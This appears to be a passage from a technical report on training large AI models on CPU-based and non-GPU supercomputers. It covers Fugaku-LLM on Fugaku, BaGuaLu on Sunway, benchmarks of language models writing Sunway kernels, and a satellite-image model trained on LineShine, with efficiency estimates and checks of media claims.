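This quickly gave them a working library to tune. UXL Foundation's *Developer Story* (2021) reports that making full use of the A64FX's vector instructions sped up training 9.2 times and inference (running a finished model) 7.8 times. The oneDNN maintainers also merged Fujitsu's Arm code generator into the main version of the library so that other Arm machines could use it.

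The first large test of training on Fugaku used CosmoFlow, a network that analyses three-dimensional simulations of the universe, rather than a language model. Fujitsu and RIKEN ran it in 2021 as their entry in MLPerf HPC, a benchmark for machine learning on supercomputers. HPCwire's *Fujitsu and RIKEN Claim 1st Place for MLPerf HPC Benchmark* reports that Fugaku trained 637 copies of the network in 8 hours and 16 minutes. A project summary in KAKEN, Japan's database of research grants, puts this at about 1.77 times the speed of other systems. It also stresses that porting and tuning software takes a lot of labour on a machine with so few ready-made tools.

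But the CosmoFlow result was weak evidence about language models, because hundreds of separate networks can train without exchanging gradients with each other. The nodes training a single large language model must stay synchronized.

The Fugaku-LLM team adapted Megatron-DeepSpeed, which combines Nvidia's Megatron-LM with Microsoft's DeepSpeed. Megatron-LM splits language models among processors, and DeepSpeed includes the memory-saving ZeRO method. Business Age's *When Artificial Intelligence met Fugaku, the world's fastest supercomputer*, evidently written before Kotoba joined, describes a version that already ran on Fugaku but still had three problems: slow multiplication of many small matrices, slow communication among groups of nodes, and unstable training in FP16.

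### Faster matrix multiplication

Small matrices mattered because of the way transformers, the standard design for language models, compute attention. A transformer divides attention among several dozen "heads", each of which compares tokens in its own way. In a typical 13-billion-parameter model, each head works with lists of only 128 numbers per token. The processor therefore has to do many small matrix multiplications, which programmers group into a single library call, an operation known as batched matrix multiplication.

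A routine designed for large matrices can handle small ones badly. Loading the registers, starting the loops and dividing the work among 48 cores all take time, and a small product has less arithmetic to offset that overhead. Attention adds about 5% to the arithmetic, but it would take up a third of the total time if it ran at a tenth of the speed of everything else.

The team tuned the matrix library for the shapes that occur in transformers. By September 2023, according to the MEXT slides, transformer training speed had risen from 10% to 25% of Fugaku's theoretical peak. The slides repeat the 50% target and conclude that transformers need a dedicated library to perform well on this processor.

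### Splitting one model across 13,824 nodes

Fugaku-LLM's training combined data, tensor and pipeline parallelism. The team used tensor and pipeline parallelism to split the model among more nodes than memory required. According to the slides, they did this to keep down the number of copies of the model.

To see why this helps, suppose each training step uses 1,728 texts of 2,048 tokens, or about 3.5 million tokens, and each copy of the model has four pipeline stages. These numbers are illustrative, because Tokyo Tech's announcement does not give the real layout or batch size.

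| Nodes sharing each matrix | Nodes per copy of the model | Copies | Texts per copy | Share of time each node waits in the pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1,728 | 1 | 75% |
| 8 | 32 | 432 | 4 | 43% |
| 24 | 96 | 144 | 12 | 20% |

With 144 copies, there are enough texts to keep the pipeline mostly full. Each node also holds fewer parameters, so it has fewer gradients to average with the other copies. In FP32, each node sends about 1.1 GB of gradient traffic per step, compared with 13 GB in the first layout.

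The drawback is more tensor-parallel communication. If each token is represented by 5,120 numbers, the activations for one text take up 42 MB in FP32. The nodes that share a layer's matrices must sum their partial results for all of these numbers several times per layer. Adding nodes to the group reduces each node's arithmetic but hardly reduces the amount of data it sends, so at some point communication takes as much time as the split saves.

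To speed up these exchanges, Nakamura, Saji and colleagues (2024), in *Speeding Up All-Reduce Communication for Large-Scale Machine Learning on Fugaku*, designed a form of all-reduce for Fugaku's Tofu network. It arranges the nodes in a ring and works roughly like this:

1. Each node cuts its list of numbers into as many chunks as there are nodes.
2. It passes one chunk to the next node, which adds its own numbers to that chunk and passes the sum on.
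3. After one trip round the ring, each node holds the finished total for one chunk.
4. The finished chunks go round once more, so that every node ends up with all of them.

Nakamura and colleagues run the ring in both directions at once, so each link carries data both ways. They also restrict messages to directly connected nodes, which avoids much of the congestion that long-distance messages can cause on a torus. They replaced some of the all-reduce operations in the language-model code with this version and measured real training speed.

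The MEXT slides report that speed rose in proportion to the number of nodes, and attribute this to the Tofu network. This result is encouraging, but less so if the team measured weak rather than strong scaling.

### What the sixfold and threefold speed-ups measure

Tokyo Tech reports that the team made computation six times as fast and communication three times as fast. Neither figure compares Fugaku with GPUs. The Japanese release attaches a reference to each:

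- **Computation, 6×:** "compared with" *Implementation of Batch Matrix Multiplication for Large Language Model Training on A64FX CPUs*, a presentation at the COOL Chips 27 conference in April 2024.
- **Communication, 3×:** "compared with" the all-reduce report by Nakamura and colleagues, from March 2024.

The wording is odd because the all-reduce report, which Yokota co-wrote, describes one of the project's own improvements. Batched matrix multiplication was also on the project's list of problems. The release most likely means that each document contains a comparison with earlier software on Fugaku. Elsewhere, the release describes both gains as relative to "existing technology", which fits this reading.

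The two language versions of the release also differ, with the Japanese applying the factor of six to computation in language-model training and the English applying it to matrix multiplication. The English version is more plausible, because a sixfold gain in the whole of training would have raised efficiency from 10% of peak to 60%, well above the team's target. The 25% in the slides is a gain of 2.5 times, but that figure dates from September 2023, and the software may have improved before the final run.

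### How long did training take?

The release describes the training time only as realistic. It gives no number of days, node-hours, tokens per second or utilisation for the final run, and it does not name the number format.

The number format matters because Fugaku's peak performance in FP16 is twice its peak in FP32. The Next Platform's *Japan Gets An LLM Compliments Of Fujitsu And RIKEN* assumes, without evidence, that the team used FP16 as much as possible. Business Age lists stable FP16 training as a problem still to solve in 2023.

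The efficiency figures from 2023 almost certainly refer to the FP32 peak. The MEXT slides base their training-time estimates on 6.76 teraflop/s per node, the FP32 peak at Fugaku's top clock speed. They multiply the ideal times by four to allow for real performance, which matches the 25% efficiency they report. Fujitsu's figures also fit the FP32 peak. At 10% and 50% of that peak, a GPT-3-sized run on 30,000 nodes would take 171 and 34 days, close to Kobayashi's 150 and 30. At the same percentages of the FP16 peak, it would take 86 and 17 days.

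With that settled, a rough estimate is possible. *Digital transformation of droplet/aerosol infection risk assessment realized on "Fugaku"* (2021) gives each node's FP32 peak at the normal clock speed as 6.144 teraflop/s. For the whole allotment:

13,824 × 6.144 teraflop/s ≈ 85 petaflop/s

The training compute was about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, so a perfectly efficient FP32 run would have taken four days. More realistic assumptions give these times:

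| Assumed share of FP32 peak | Same speed as a share of FP16 peak | Sustained speed (petaflop/s) | Days | Million node-hours | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 8.5 | 40 | 13.4 | 109,000 |
| 25% | 12.5% | 21 | 16 | 5.4 | 272,000 |
| 50% | 25% | 42 | 8 | 2.7 | 544,000 |

The middle row uses the efficiency the team had reached by September 2023. That figure may be optimistic for the final run, because it could come from short tests on fewer nodes, and long runs lose time to failures and restarts. Even at that efficiency, each node would have processed only about 20 tokens per second.

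The project's dates give a firmer but much looser lower limit on training speed. CyberAgent joined on 15 August 2023, and the model was released 269 days later, on 10 May 2024. If the main run fell within that period, it sustained at least 1.3 petaflop/s, or 1.5% of the FP32 peak. The dates are consistent with any utilisation between 1.5% and the 50% target, so Fugaku-LLM shows that a CPU-based machine can complete a training run of this size, but not how efficiently it did so.

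The Next Platform suggests that the whole of Fugaku could train a model of 150 billion parameters on 4.37 trillion tokens, since the run used only 8.7% of the nodes. Both figures are 11.5 times those of the original run, so training would require about 132 times as much compute. It would take 11.5 times as long even if the full machine were just as efficient.

### How good was the model?

Fugaku-LLM scored 5.5 on Japanese MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions in eight categories, with answers marked out of ten. Tokyo Tech called this the best result among open models that Japanese developers had trained on their own data. The model scored 9.18 in the humanities category.

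The categories carry equal weight, so given the high humanities score, an average of 5.5 means that the other seven, which include reasoning, mathematics and coding, averaged only about 5.0. A model trained on so much Japanese text might well write fluently about history or society and still struggle to solve problems.

Tokyo Tech's ranking also left out the most obvious competitors, foreign models that Japanese teams had trained further, and the announcement doesn't compare Fugaku-LLM with them anywhere else. Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, which took about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP for the 13-billion-parameter version. That is five times the training compute of Fugaku-LLM, even before a Japanese team trains the model further. "Best" therefore does not necessarily mean the best Japanese-speaking model that anyone could download.

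Yokota's group worked on both approaches. *Distributed Parallel Training of Large Language Models*, by Fujii and Yokota, describes the training of Swallow, a Japanese model based on Llama 2. The team trained it in BF16 on Nvidia A100 GPUs at ABCI, a national computing facility for AI. Later versions of Swallow started from newer foreign models, including Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 2, and so inherited Meta's and Google's improvements, which a team training from scratch has to pay for itself.

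Training from scratch still has advantages that benchmarks do not measure. The team could choose all the data, and the model did not depend on a foreign company's licence. Tokyo Tech also stressed economic security, because Fujitsu designed the processors and the project did not need to buy scarce GPUs.

### Japan's return to GPUs

Japan's later national language models mostly used GPUs, including those trained from scratch. The largest early example came from LLM-jp, a collaboration led by the National Institute of Informatics. Yokota helped set up its computing environment, according to *LLM-jp* (2024). According to NEDO's *Building an Open GPT-3-Class Large Language Model Strong in Japanese*, the government-funded project trained a 172-billion-parameter model on about 400 billion tokens before the work moved to other computers.

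NVIDIA reports that the training run on its H100 GPUs eventually covered 2.1 trillion tokens. By the usual rule, that takes 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, over 70 times as much as Fugaku-LLM. The 13,824 Fugaku nodes would need more than three years to do this at 25% of their FP32 peak. The team switched much of the arithmetic from BF16 to an 8-bit format, which made training 1.4 times as fast. Each H100 then sustained about 550 teraflop/s, 45 times the FP16 peak of a Fugaku node. The node's A64FX processor does not support 8-bit floating-point arithmetic.

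The National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT) also chose a GPU machine, ABCI 3.0, to train test models of 8 and 16 billion parameters in early 2025, according to ABCI's *Building a Training Environment for LLM Pre-training*. NICT was preparing for larger runs on 22.9 TB of Japanese text that it had selected from 38 billion web pages.

Training on GPUs also took engineering work. LLM-jp had to fix packet loss between GPUs on its first platform. According to slides about Swallow on Speaker Deck, maintaining software libraries took up a third of the project's time, and one bug made a model learn more slowly but was hard to detect in small experiments. But Fugaku's users had to solve more of their problems alone, because GPU users share theirs with thousands of other teams, and one team's fix can help them all.

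Fugaku now has a different role in AI. A GitHub guide to its software covers neural networks that replace slow parts of a simulation, programs that combine simulation with AI, and running models for scientific work. These applications use neural networks closely with simulations, where Fugaku's general-purpose processors and fast memory are more useful than in training a large language model.

Fugaku's successor, FugakuNEXT, will have GPUs. RIKEN announced in August 2025 that Nvidia would design them and Fujitsu would design the CPUs, with the machine due to start operating around 2030. RIKEN wants a single system that is fast at both simulation and AI.

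The Fugaku-LLM team had already argued for something close to this in 2023. Its MEXT slides compare the A64FX's 13.5 teraflop/s in FP16 with 1,979 for the H100. The H100 figure counts a feature that skips zeros in specially prepared networks. Without that feature, the H100's peak is about half as high, which is still more than 70 times the A64FX's. Its memory bandwidth is only about 3.3 times as high. According to the slides, the gap in FP16 speed carries over directly to real deep-learning performance.

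The team regarded high memory bandwidth as a basic requirement and expected arithmetic speed to decide which chips succeeded. It argued that memory becomes the bottleneck only once low-precision matrix arithmetic is fast enough. Some supercomputer designers might still have preferred to spend their budget on memory, since the speed of running a finished language model often depends on how fast the processor can fetch the weights. By 2023, the growth of AI had weakened the case Domke and colleagues made against matrix engines in 2021.

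## What did the brain-scale runs on Sunway achieve?

In April 2022, two years before the release of Fugaku-LLM, a Chinese team presented BaGuaLu, a system for training far larger models on the new Sunway machine. Ma, He and colleagues (2022) reported in *BAGUALU* that they had trained a model with 14.5 trillion parameters at over 1 exaflop/s. They also said the system could train one with 174 trillion parameters, comparable to the number of synapses (connections between nerve cells) in a human brain. Most of the 25 researchers worked at Tsinghua University, and the others at Zhejiang Lab and Alibaba's DAMO Academy.

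An exaflop/s was a remarkable speed for training in 2022. The parameter counts are much less impressive, because adding parameters to this kind of model requires more memory but very little extra arithmetic. The team does not seem to have released a model that anyone else could use.

### Deep learning on the previous machine

Researchers had already trained neural networks on Sunway TaihuLight, the older machine. *swCaffe* describes an adaptation of Caffe, a framework then widely used for image recognition, and warns that moving existing software across unchanged often gave extremely poor performance. One reason was how the chip divides work between its cores. In each core group, the 64 computing cores could together do 742 gigaflop/s and the managing core only 11.6, so a program that stayed on the managing core used less than 2% of the available speed.

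Moving data to the computing cores also required care. Copying through the managing core ran at 9.9 GB/s, while copying through the computing cores' local memories reached about 28 GB/s. The faster route worked well only if each core moved more than 2 KB at a time. The chip had no native FP32 arithmetic, so the cores exchanged numbers in FP64 and converted them as they went. The team had to redesign each type of network layer around these constraints.

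After all this, one TaihuLight node trained image-recognition networks at 23% to 119% of the speed of Nvidia's K40m, a GPU from 2013. The largest runs used 1,024 nodes, or 2.5% of the machine.

### Why a mixture of experts?

A dense network with 174 trillion parameters would have been impractical to train even on the new machine. At six operations per parameter, each token would take about 10^15 FLOP, so a machine sustaining 1 exaflop/s would process fewer than a thousand tokens per second. Training on 380 billion tokens, as Fugaku-LLM did, would take more than 12 years.

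BaGuaLu trains mixture-of-experts models, in which a small router network sends each token to one or a few experts. Adding experts therefore hardly changes the amount of arithmetic per token.

Among more recent models, those with more parameters do not always need more arithmetic per token. *BaGuaLu-2* (Zhai, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which describes a successor system for GPUs, lists DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, and Kimi K2 with 1,040 billion, 32.6 billion of them active. Kimi K2 is 55% larger but needs 12% less arithmetic per token.

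A very large parameter count did not require a very large computer either. In 2021, Alibaba researchers trained a 10-trillion-parameter mixture of experts on 512 GPUs in ten days. The comparison with BaGuaLu is not exact, because the model's layers shared parameters for part of the training, which reduced the computing resources needed. Still, it shows that a parameter count such as BaGuaLu's 14.5 trillion is a poor measure of how much training a model has had.

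Mixtures of experts also suited the new Sunway machine's memory, which is slow but plentiful, because every expert has to be stored but each is idle most of the time. BaGuaLu ran on 96,000 nodes, which together had 37.4 million cores and 9.2 petabytes (PB) of memory.

### Inside the chip

Sunway programs usually divide the work in two stages. MPI, a standard system for passing messages, connects the processes on different nodes, and a library called athread starts tasks on the computing cores. In *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy*, each process controls one of the chip's six core groups. *Towards Exascale Computation for Turbomachinery Flows* (2023) describes the Sunway Accelerate Computing Architecture, the platform that supports this style of programming.

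One core group has only 16 GB of memory, enough for the training state of about a billion parameters. A program can instead treat the six groups as one large processor with 96 GB. Its cores then often have to fetch data from another group's memory over the chip's ring network.

BaGuaLu's engineers reduced the load on the ring by having each core on the diagonal of the 8 × 8 grid merge the memory accesses for its row, using messages between cores. Zheng Weimin, a BaGuaLu co-author, described the method in a talk covered by Xie and Zhang (2023) in the *Guiyang Daily*. Every row has exactly one diagonal core, so eight cores can fetch data for all 64. A few large requests use the memory much better than many small ones, as the *swCaffe* team had found on the older chip.

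### Dividing the model among 96,000 nodes

BaGuaLu combines expert and data parallelism. It splits the experts across the nodes, but gives each node its own copy of the layers that every token uses, such as attention, and its own share of the batch. Zheng said that this combination was up to 1.6 times as fast as other strategies.

The best arrangement depends on the network. Nodes can all communicate at full speed within groups of 256, which the reference page *New Sunway* calls supernodes, but between groups the bandwidth drops to 3/16. On TaihuLight it dropped slightly less, to a quarter.

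Ideally, each supernode would therefore hold a complete set of experts. Tokens could then reach any expert without using the narrow links, and the supernodes would only need to exchange gradients. But a supernode's 24.6 TB of memory can hold the full training state of only about 1.5 trillion parameters, at 16 bytes each. By this measure, a 14.5-trillion-parameter model needs at least ten supernodes and a 174-trillion-parameter model at least 114, even before counting activations, so many of these models' tokens have to travel between supernodes.

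Ma and colleagues handle these long-distance transfers with a two-level all-to-all exchange. In a simple version covering all 96,000 nodes, or 375 supernodes, it would work like this:

1. Number the nodes in every supernode from 1 to 256. Each node sorts its outgoing tokens by the number of the node they are going to, and sends each bundle to the node with that number in its own supernode.
2. Node 1 in each supernode now has all the tokens from that supernode that are going to any node 1. It sends one bundle to node 1 in each of the other 374 supernodes. The other nodes do the same with their counterparts.

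Each node sends 255 messages in the first step and 374 in the second. In a direct exchange it would send 95,999, most of them tiny. Each message takes a fixed amount of time to start, so combining them saves time, and it also makes congestion easier to control. But it doesn't reduce the amount of data that has to leave each supernode, so the narrow links still limit the speed.

### Balancing the experts

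A mixture of experts can also slow down when the router sends too many tokens to the same expert. The other nodes have to wait for that expert's node before starting the next layer. BaGuaLu therefore balances the load. A common way to do this is to limit the number of tokens each expert accepts and send the rest to experts with spare capacity.

A speed measurement doesn't show how balancing affects learning. A token sent to its second- or third-ranked expert is processed just as fast, but the model may learn less from it.

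The later GPU work suggests that engineers can reduce imbalance but not get rid of it. Zhai and colleagues measured each training step on a large cluster and found that the imbalance was below 1.2 times the balanced load in 97.1% of steps, but as high as 2.6 times in the others. At that peak, an average expert would be idle for about 60% of the time the busiest one took to finish.

They argue that such spikes are unavoidable, because the usual corrections rely on how busy the experts were in earlier steps and cannot account for an unusual batch in advance. The spikes can also use up a device's memory and crash the run. In a test on 512 GPUs, restarting took 284 seconds, as long as 16 normal steps. Settings cautious enough to prevent the crashes lowered utilisation from 30.0% to 24.6%.

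### Optimizer states and mixed precision

Expert parallelism leaves some duplication, because every node keeps a copy of the layers that all tokens use. If those layers had a billion parameters, their full training state would take 16 GB on every node, a sixth of its memory. The FP32 master weights and Adam's averages would make up 12 GB of that.

BaGuaLu splits the optimizer states across nodes to avoid this, much as ZeRO does. In the example, the duplicated state falls from 16 GB per node to little more than 4 GB. The same method helps when an expert has several copies.

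BaGuaLu does much of its arithmetic in FP16, which rounds numbers below about 3 × 10^-8 to zero, and gradients can easily be that small. Loss scaling prevents this by multiplying the loss by a large number, such as 1,024, before the backward pass. Every gradient is then 1,024 times as large, so one of 10^-8 becomes about 10^-5, which FP16 can represent. The optimizer divides the gradients by 1,024 in FP32 before it updates the weights.

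The scale can't be too large, because FP16 also has a maximum value, 65,504. Training software commonly adjusts the scale during the run. If a gradient overflows, the software skips that update and lowers the scale. After a long stretch without overflows, it raises the scale again.

### Three models and three different results

Reports about BaGuaLu often conflate three models that the team used for different purposes. The memory figures below assume 16 bytes per parameter and exclude activations.

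| Parameters | Training state | Share of the 96,000 nodes' memory | What the team did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.93 trillion | 31 TB | 0.3% | Trained it and tracked the loss |
| 14.5 trillion | 232 TB | 2.5% | Timed training at over 1 exaflop/s |
| 174 trillion | 2,784 TB | 30% | Showed that it fits and runs |

The 1.93-trillion-parameter run is the best evidence that the system works correctly. A mistake in the gradients, the exchange of tokens or the loss scaling could easily stop a model from learning, so such mistakes are less likely if the loss falls. But the loss usually falls quickly early in training, long before a model can do anything useful.

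The 14.5-trillion-parameter result is a speed measurement. Such a measurement needs only enough steps to get a steady average, and the result is much the same whether or not the model learns anything. If the machine had sustained 1 exaflop/s for a full day, it would have done 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP, almost three times the training compute of Fugaku-LLM. The hardware could therefore have supported a serious training run for its time, provided it stayed reliable for long enough.

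The 174-trillion-parameter result mainly showed that Sunway had enough memory to hold a model of that size, which few other computers could have done in 2022. The model's training state would have filled the memory of about 35,000 Nvidia A100 GPUs with 80 GB each, though a GPU cluster could have moved some of it to the ordinary memory of its host computers. Fitting the model on Sunway was an engineering achievement, but it doesn't show that anyone could have trained the model well.

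### How much of the peak did it reach?

The FP16 peak of 96,000 Sunway chips is:

96,000 × 55.3 teraflop/s ≈ 5.3 exaflop/s

At 1 exaflop/s, BaGuaLu therefore used about 19% of the peak, or 10.4 teraflop/s per node. That equals the MFU if the team counted only the arithmetic the model requires. If it also counted a full repeat of the forward pass, done to save memory, the MFU is about 14%.

Tom's Hardware's *China Builds Brain-Scale AI Model Using ExaFLOPS Supercomputer* questioned the machine's stated speed because there were two figures, 5.3 and 4.4 exaflop/s. These probably measure different things. The higher figure matches the peak above, and the lower matches the mixed-precision speed that *Closing the "Quantum Supremacy" Gap* reported for simulating a quantum circuit.

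That simulation ran at about three-quarters of the machine's 16-bit peak. The 19% looks low next to it, but better next to other demanding programs. *PWDFT-SW* (2024) cites a materials simulation that reached 5% of peak on 35.9 million Sunway cores. LineShine's image-compression run reached 15.7% four years later, on a chip with matrix engines and much faster memory, although the two models are too different for a close comparison.

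The batch size is a more serious concern. If each of the 96,000 nodes processes just one text of 2,048 tokens, each training step covers 197 million tokens. The large language-model runs that Zhang and colleagues list used 4 to 20 million tokens per step. Much of the arithmetic in a run with 197 million could therefore be wasted, even though all of it would count towards the exaflop.

Making the batch smaller would slow the machine down. A batch of 4 million tokens split among 96,000 nodes gives each node about 42 tokens. If each node has one expert and each token visits one expert, a node would fetch the expert's weights from memory to process only 42 tokens, or about 42 operations per byte. The chip needs 180 operations per byte to run at full speed, so memory bandwidth alone would limit the expert layers to less than a quarter of their peak speed in the forward pass, before any network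 delay. Using fewer nodes would ease both problems, but the run would no longer have the whole machine's speed.

### Was it as sophisticated as a human brain?

The South China Morning Post (SCMP) reported in *China supercomputer achieves global first with 'brain-scale' AI model* that the supercomputer had run a model "as sophisticated as a human brain". It said the team had trained the 174-trillion-parameter model on the supercomputer, and gave autonomous vehicles and facial recognition as possible uses.

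Ma and colleagues had made the narrower claim that the system "has the capability to train" models of that size, and they compared only the number of parameters with the number of synapses. Estimates usually put the human brain at around one hundred trillion synapses or in the hundreds of trillions, so the two numbers are similar in size.

But a parameter count comparable to the brain's synapse count is not evidence of intelligence. A network's parameters start as random numbers, and an untrained network with 174 trillion of them is no more capable than one with a thousand. A model's abilities depend on the data and computation used to set those numbers. A single stored number is also at best a crude stand-in for a synapse, which responds over time and changes as the brain learns.

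The use of experts weakens the comparison further, because most of the 174 trillion parameters are idle for any given token.

The Decoder, an AI news site, more carefully described the work as a set of experiments that also exposed the hurdles supercomputers still had to overcome. It presented the giant multimodal models (which learn from images as well as text) as something the team hoped to build later. Tsinghua University's project page, *BaGuaLu*, describes the system and its speed but offers no model to download.

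### Language-model work on Sunway since 2022

Later research on the Sunway machine has concentrated on training ordinary language models faster. *SWattention* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) focuses on attention. For a text of 8,192 tokens, one attention head produces 67 million scores, one for each pair of tokens. In FP16 these scores take up 134 MB, more than the combined local memory of all the chip's computing cores.

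The usual solution on GPUs is FlashAttention, which works through the table in small blocks. It keeps running totals as it goes, so it never has to write the full table to main memory. Wu and colleagues adapted this method to Sunway in three ways:

- They divided the work first among the six core groups and then among the 64 computing cores in each.
- They chose block sizes to suit the local memory.
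- They fetched the data for later blocks while the cores were still computing.

This made attention about 2.5 times as fast in mixed-precision training and about twice as fast in FP32. It also allowed texts of up to 16,000 tokens without running out of memory. Overall, GPT-style models trained up to 1.26 times as fast. If the mixed-precision and overall gains come from the same set-up, attention had taken about a third of the training time. Attention usually accounts for a much smaller share of the arithmetic, so the earlier attention code was very inefficient.

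In *SwFormer*, Wu, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tuned programs that use all six core groups as one processor. Most earlier work had tuned for a single core group, although large models benefit from the groups' combined memory. Their software cuts each operation into small tiles, measures in advance which tile sizes run fastest, and sometimes merges small tiles into larger ones. It also lets several core groups share the work of one attention head.

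For GPT-3-style models with 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, tiling made training up to 1.27 times as fast as with the existing libraries. The software can also reorder tiles from different operations to keep more of the hardware busy, which gave a further speedup of up to 1.32 times. Gains this large, three years after BaGuaLu, suggest that the standard libraries had left much of the chip's speed unused. The models in *SwFormer* are about the size of Fugaku-LLM and more than a thousand times smaller than BaGuaLu's 14.5-trillion-parameter model.

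Zheng was still encouraging companies to train on the machine at the end of 2024. He said in an interview that training a large model on a supercomputer would cost a sixth as much as on Nvidia hardware, and suggested the Sunway machine in Qingdao (Zhou, 2024, *In conversation with Academician Zheng Weimin*). He explained that the state had paid for China's supercomputers and that some had spare capacity. The price users would pay therefore does not have to cover the cost of building the machine. Zheng gave no example of a company that had trained a model at that price.

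Several of the researchers behind BaGuaLu have since turned to training on GPUs. Jidong Zhai, a senior author on the 2022 paper, also led BaGuaLu-2, which trains a model with 1.04 trillion parameters on 12,288 GPUs. The model is less than 1% of the size of the 174-trillion-parameter model that made headlines, but the system sustains over 2 exaflop/s, twice the speed on Sunway, at an MFU of 35%. Each GPU has about 16 times the throughput of a Sunway node.

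BaGuaLu's influence on software has outlasted interest in its parameter counts. *TopoEP* (2026), which also balances experts according to the network's layout, still cites it. Sunway's hardware is changing too. *SW-Inf* (2026) describes how to run transformers on a Sunway AI accelerator card, a type of separate device that the 2022 machine did not use.

### Can language models write the software?

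Much of the work described above was writing kernels, the short, heavily tuned routines that do the arithmetic. If AI could write them, an unusual processor would be less of a handicap. *CodegenBench* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models, including versions of Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen, by asking each to write 20 common kernels for Sunway and the same 20 for Kunpeng, a family of Arm processors.

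The results for four of the models show the range:

| Model | Sunway: correct attempts | Sunway: solved within five attempts | Kunpeng: correct attempts | Kunpeng: solved within five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48% | 50% | 64% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33% | 50% | 58% | 65% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 22% | 35% | 14% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 0% | 21% | 50% |

Three other models also failed on every Sunway kernel. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the nine, solved 10 of the 20. It got those 10 right almost every time and never solved the others, so more attempts would not have helped much.

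Li and colleagues attribute the poor results mainly to a lack of public Sunway code for models to learn from. They conclude that automatic porting to Sunway is impractical. Human programmers also have few working examples to copy and few people outside the Sunway community to ask.

The correct kernels were nearly always faster than the code they replaced, but this is a weak test because the original code was unoptimised. It does not show whether a model could match the hand-tuned routines in *SWattention* or *SwFormer*, where the hard part is getting close to the chip's full speed.

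However, the test probably understates what AI can now do for a Sunway programmer. The models date from spring 2026 or earlier, and none are from OpenAI or Google. Each attempt was a single request, so a model could not compile its code, read the error messages and try again, as a coding agent would. The test also used TaihuLight's older chip, whose computing cores have a quarter as much local memory as the new chip's.

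The Kunpeng results are more encouraging for other CPU-based machines. Most of the models did better on Kunpeng, and Li and colleagues point out that the models have far more public code to learn from for Arm's standard instruction set. The Kunpeng processor used has vector units, matrix engines and high-bandwidth memory, the same main features as LineShine's LX2.

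## What has the LineShine supercomputer trained?

Researchers have published two very large training runs on LineShine, both of which ran at more than 1 exaflop/s. One trained a 6.3-billion-parameter model that reconstructs heavily compressed satellite images, and the other trained a model that predicts the forces on atoms. As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a language-model training run on the machine.

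LineShine is still new. Work on its hardware began in 2023, according to Dongarra. The National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen unveiled it in April 2026, according to *Extreme-Scale Atomistic Simulation of Real-Temperature Magnetic Skyrmion Dynamics by Coupled Spin-Lattice Modeling* (2026), a physics study that used the machine. Two months later, LineShine took first place on the TOP500 list with 2.198 exaflop/s on Linpack, the FP64 benchmark, displacing the American machine El Capitan, which had reached 1.809. The record run took four and a half hours, according to Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who keeps a reference page on LineShine.

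### The mixed-precision benchmark

LineShine's result on HPL-MxP, 7.92 exaflop/s, seems more relevant to AI because the test does most of its calculations in 16-bit arithmetic. It then corrects the approximate answer until it is as accurate as an FP64 solution.

The HPL-MxP result shows that matrix engines across the whole machine can work together at 73% of their 16-bit peak. Training also needs them to work together, but it involves smaller matrices, operations limited by memory speed, and an exchange of gradients every few seconds. The fastest 16-bit training run on LineShine sustained 1.54 exaflop/s, less than a fifth of the HPL-MxP speed, so the benchmark is better treated as an upper limit on training speed than as an estimate of it.

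El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora, three American machines with GPUs, all beat LineShine on this test, and Tom's Hardware concludes from this that LineShine's use for AI is limited. That may well be true, but the ranking is weak evidence for it, because some machines can slow down much more than others between a benchmark and a real training run.

### A model that fills in satellite images

Zhang and colleagues wanted to shrink satellite images by a factor of up to 10,000. At that level, the compressed file no longer contains enough detail to rebuild the image. Their system adds the missing detail from a model that has learned what the Earth usually looks like:

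1. An existing compression program on the satellite reduces the image to a tiny file.
2. A small network, also on the satellite, turns the file into control tokens.
3. On the ground, the large model starts with random noise and gradually turns it into an encoded image, guided by the control tokens, the location and the date.
4. A decoder converts the encoded image into an ordinary one.

The team trained the large model by flow matching, which mixes a real encoded image with noise and trains the model to predict which way to change the mixture to get closer to the image. In one example, the system stored 652 TB of images in 139 GB. Image classifiers trained on the reconstructions scored between 0.7 and 3.9 points lower on a standard accuracy measure than classifiers trained on the originals.

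The large model is a dense transformer with 36 layers and 30 attention heads, and it represents each token as 3,840 numbers. The tokens stand for pieces of an image, but the model does much the same matrix multiplications as a language model of its size. The run is therefore fairly good evidence of how fast LineShine could do the arithmetic of language-model training.

### Making the software ten times as fast

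LineShine has much of the usual software for AI. Lockwood lists a Linux operating system, Huawei's Kunpeng Math Library for matrix arithmetic, and PyTorch. Dongarra describes compilers and tools that automatically convert suitable calculations into SME instructions, which drive the LX2's matrix engines.

Training was still slow with these tools alone. With the vendor's matrix library, one training step of the 6-billion-parameter model took 51 seconds on a single node. Zhang and colleagues reduced this to 5 seconds through four changes, which the table adds one at a time.

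| Software version | 3-billion model (s) | 6-billion model (s) | 8-billion model (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's matrix library | 21.56 | 51.31 | Out of memory |
| Better use of HBM and DDR | 12.74 | 26.32 | 37.15 |
| New vector and matrix kernels | 3.57 | 7.68 | 10.53 |
| Faster communication | 3.03 | 6.12 | 8.46 |
| Asynchronous runtime | 2.54 | 4.98 | 7.35 |

Each cluster of 38 cores has only 4 GB of HBM, so the team had to choose which data to put there. They timed each operation with its data in HBM and in DDR. Using HBM instead of DDR cut the backward pass of attention from 38.0 to 19.5 milliseconds, but the forward pass of a linear layer only from 6.2 to 5.4 milliseconds.

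The team therefore put almost all the data for the backward pass in HBM. Most of it is short-lived, so the space is soon free. Parameter gradients have to last longer, so the software moves them to DDR. In the forward pass, only the outputs of attention go in HBM, and they stay there only until the software converts them from 32 to 16 bits.

The new kernels gave the largest gain, making the 6-billion-parameter model 3.4 times as fast. The team wrote two matrix kernels, one that computes results in 64 × 16 blocks and one that uses 16 × 64 blocks. Both shapes fill all four of a core's FP32 tiles, which is necessary for the matrix engine to run at full speed. The software chooses a kernel based on the shape of the matrices, to keep the numbers it reuses most in the cache.

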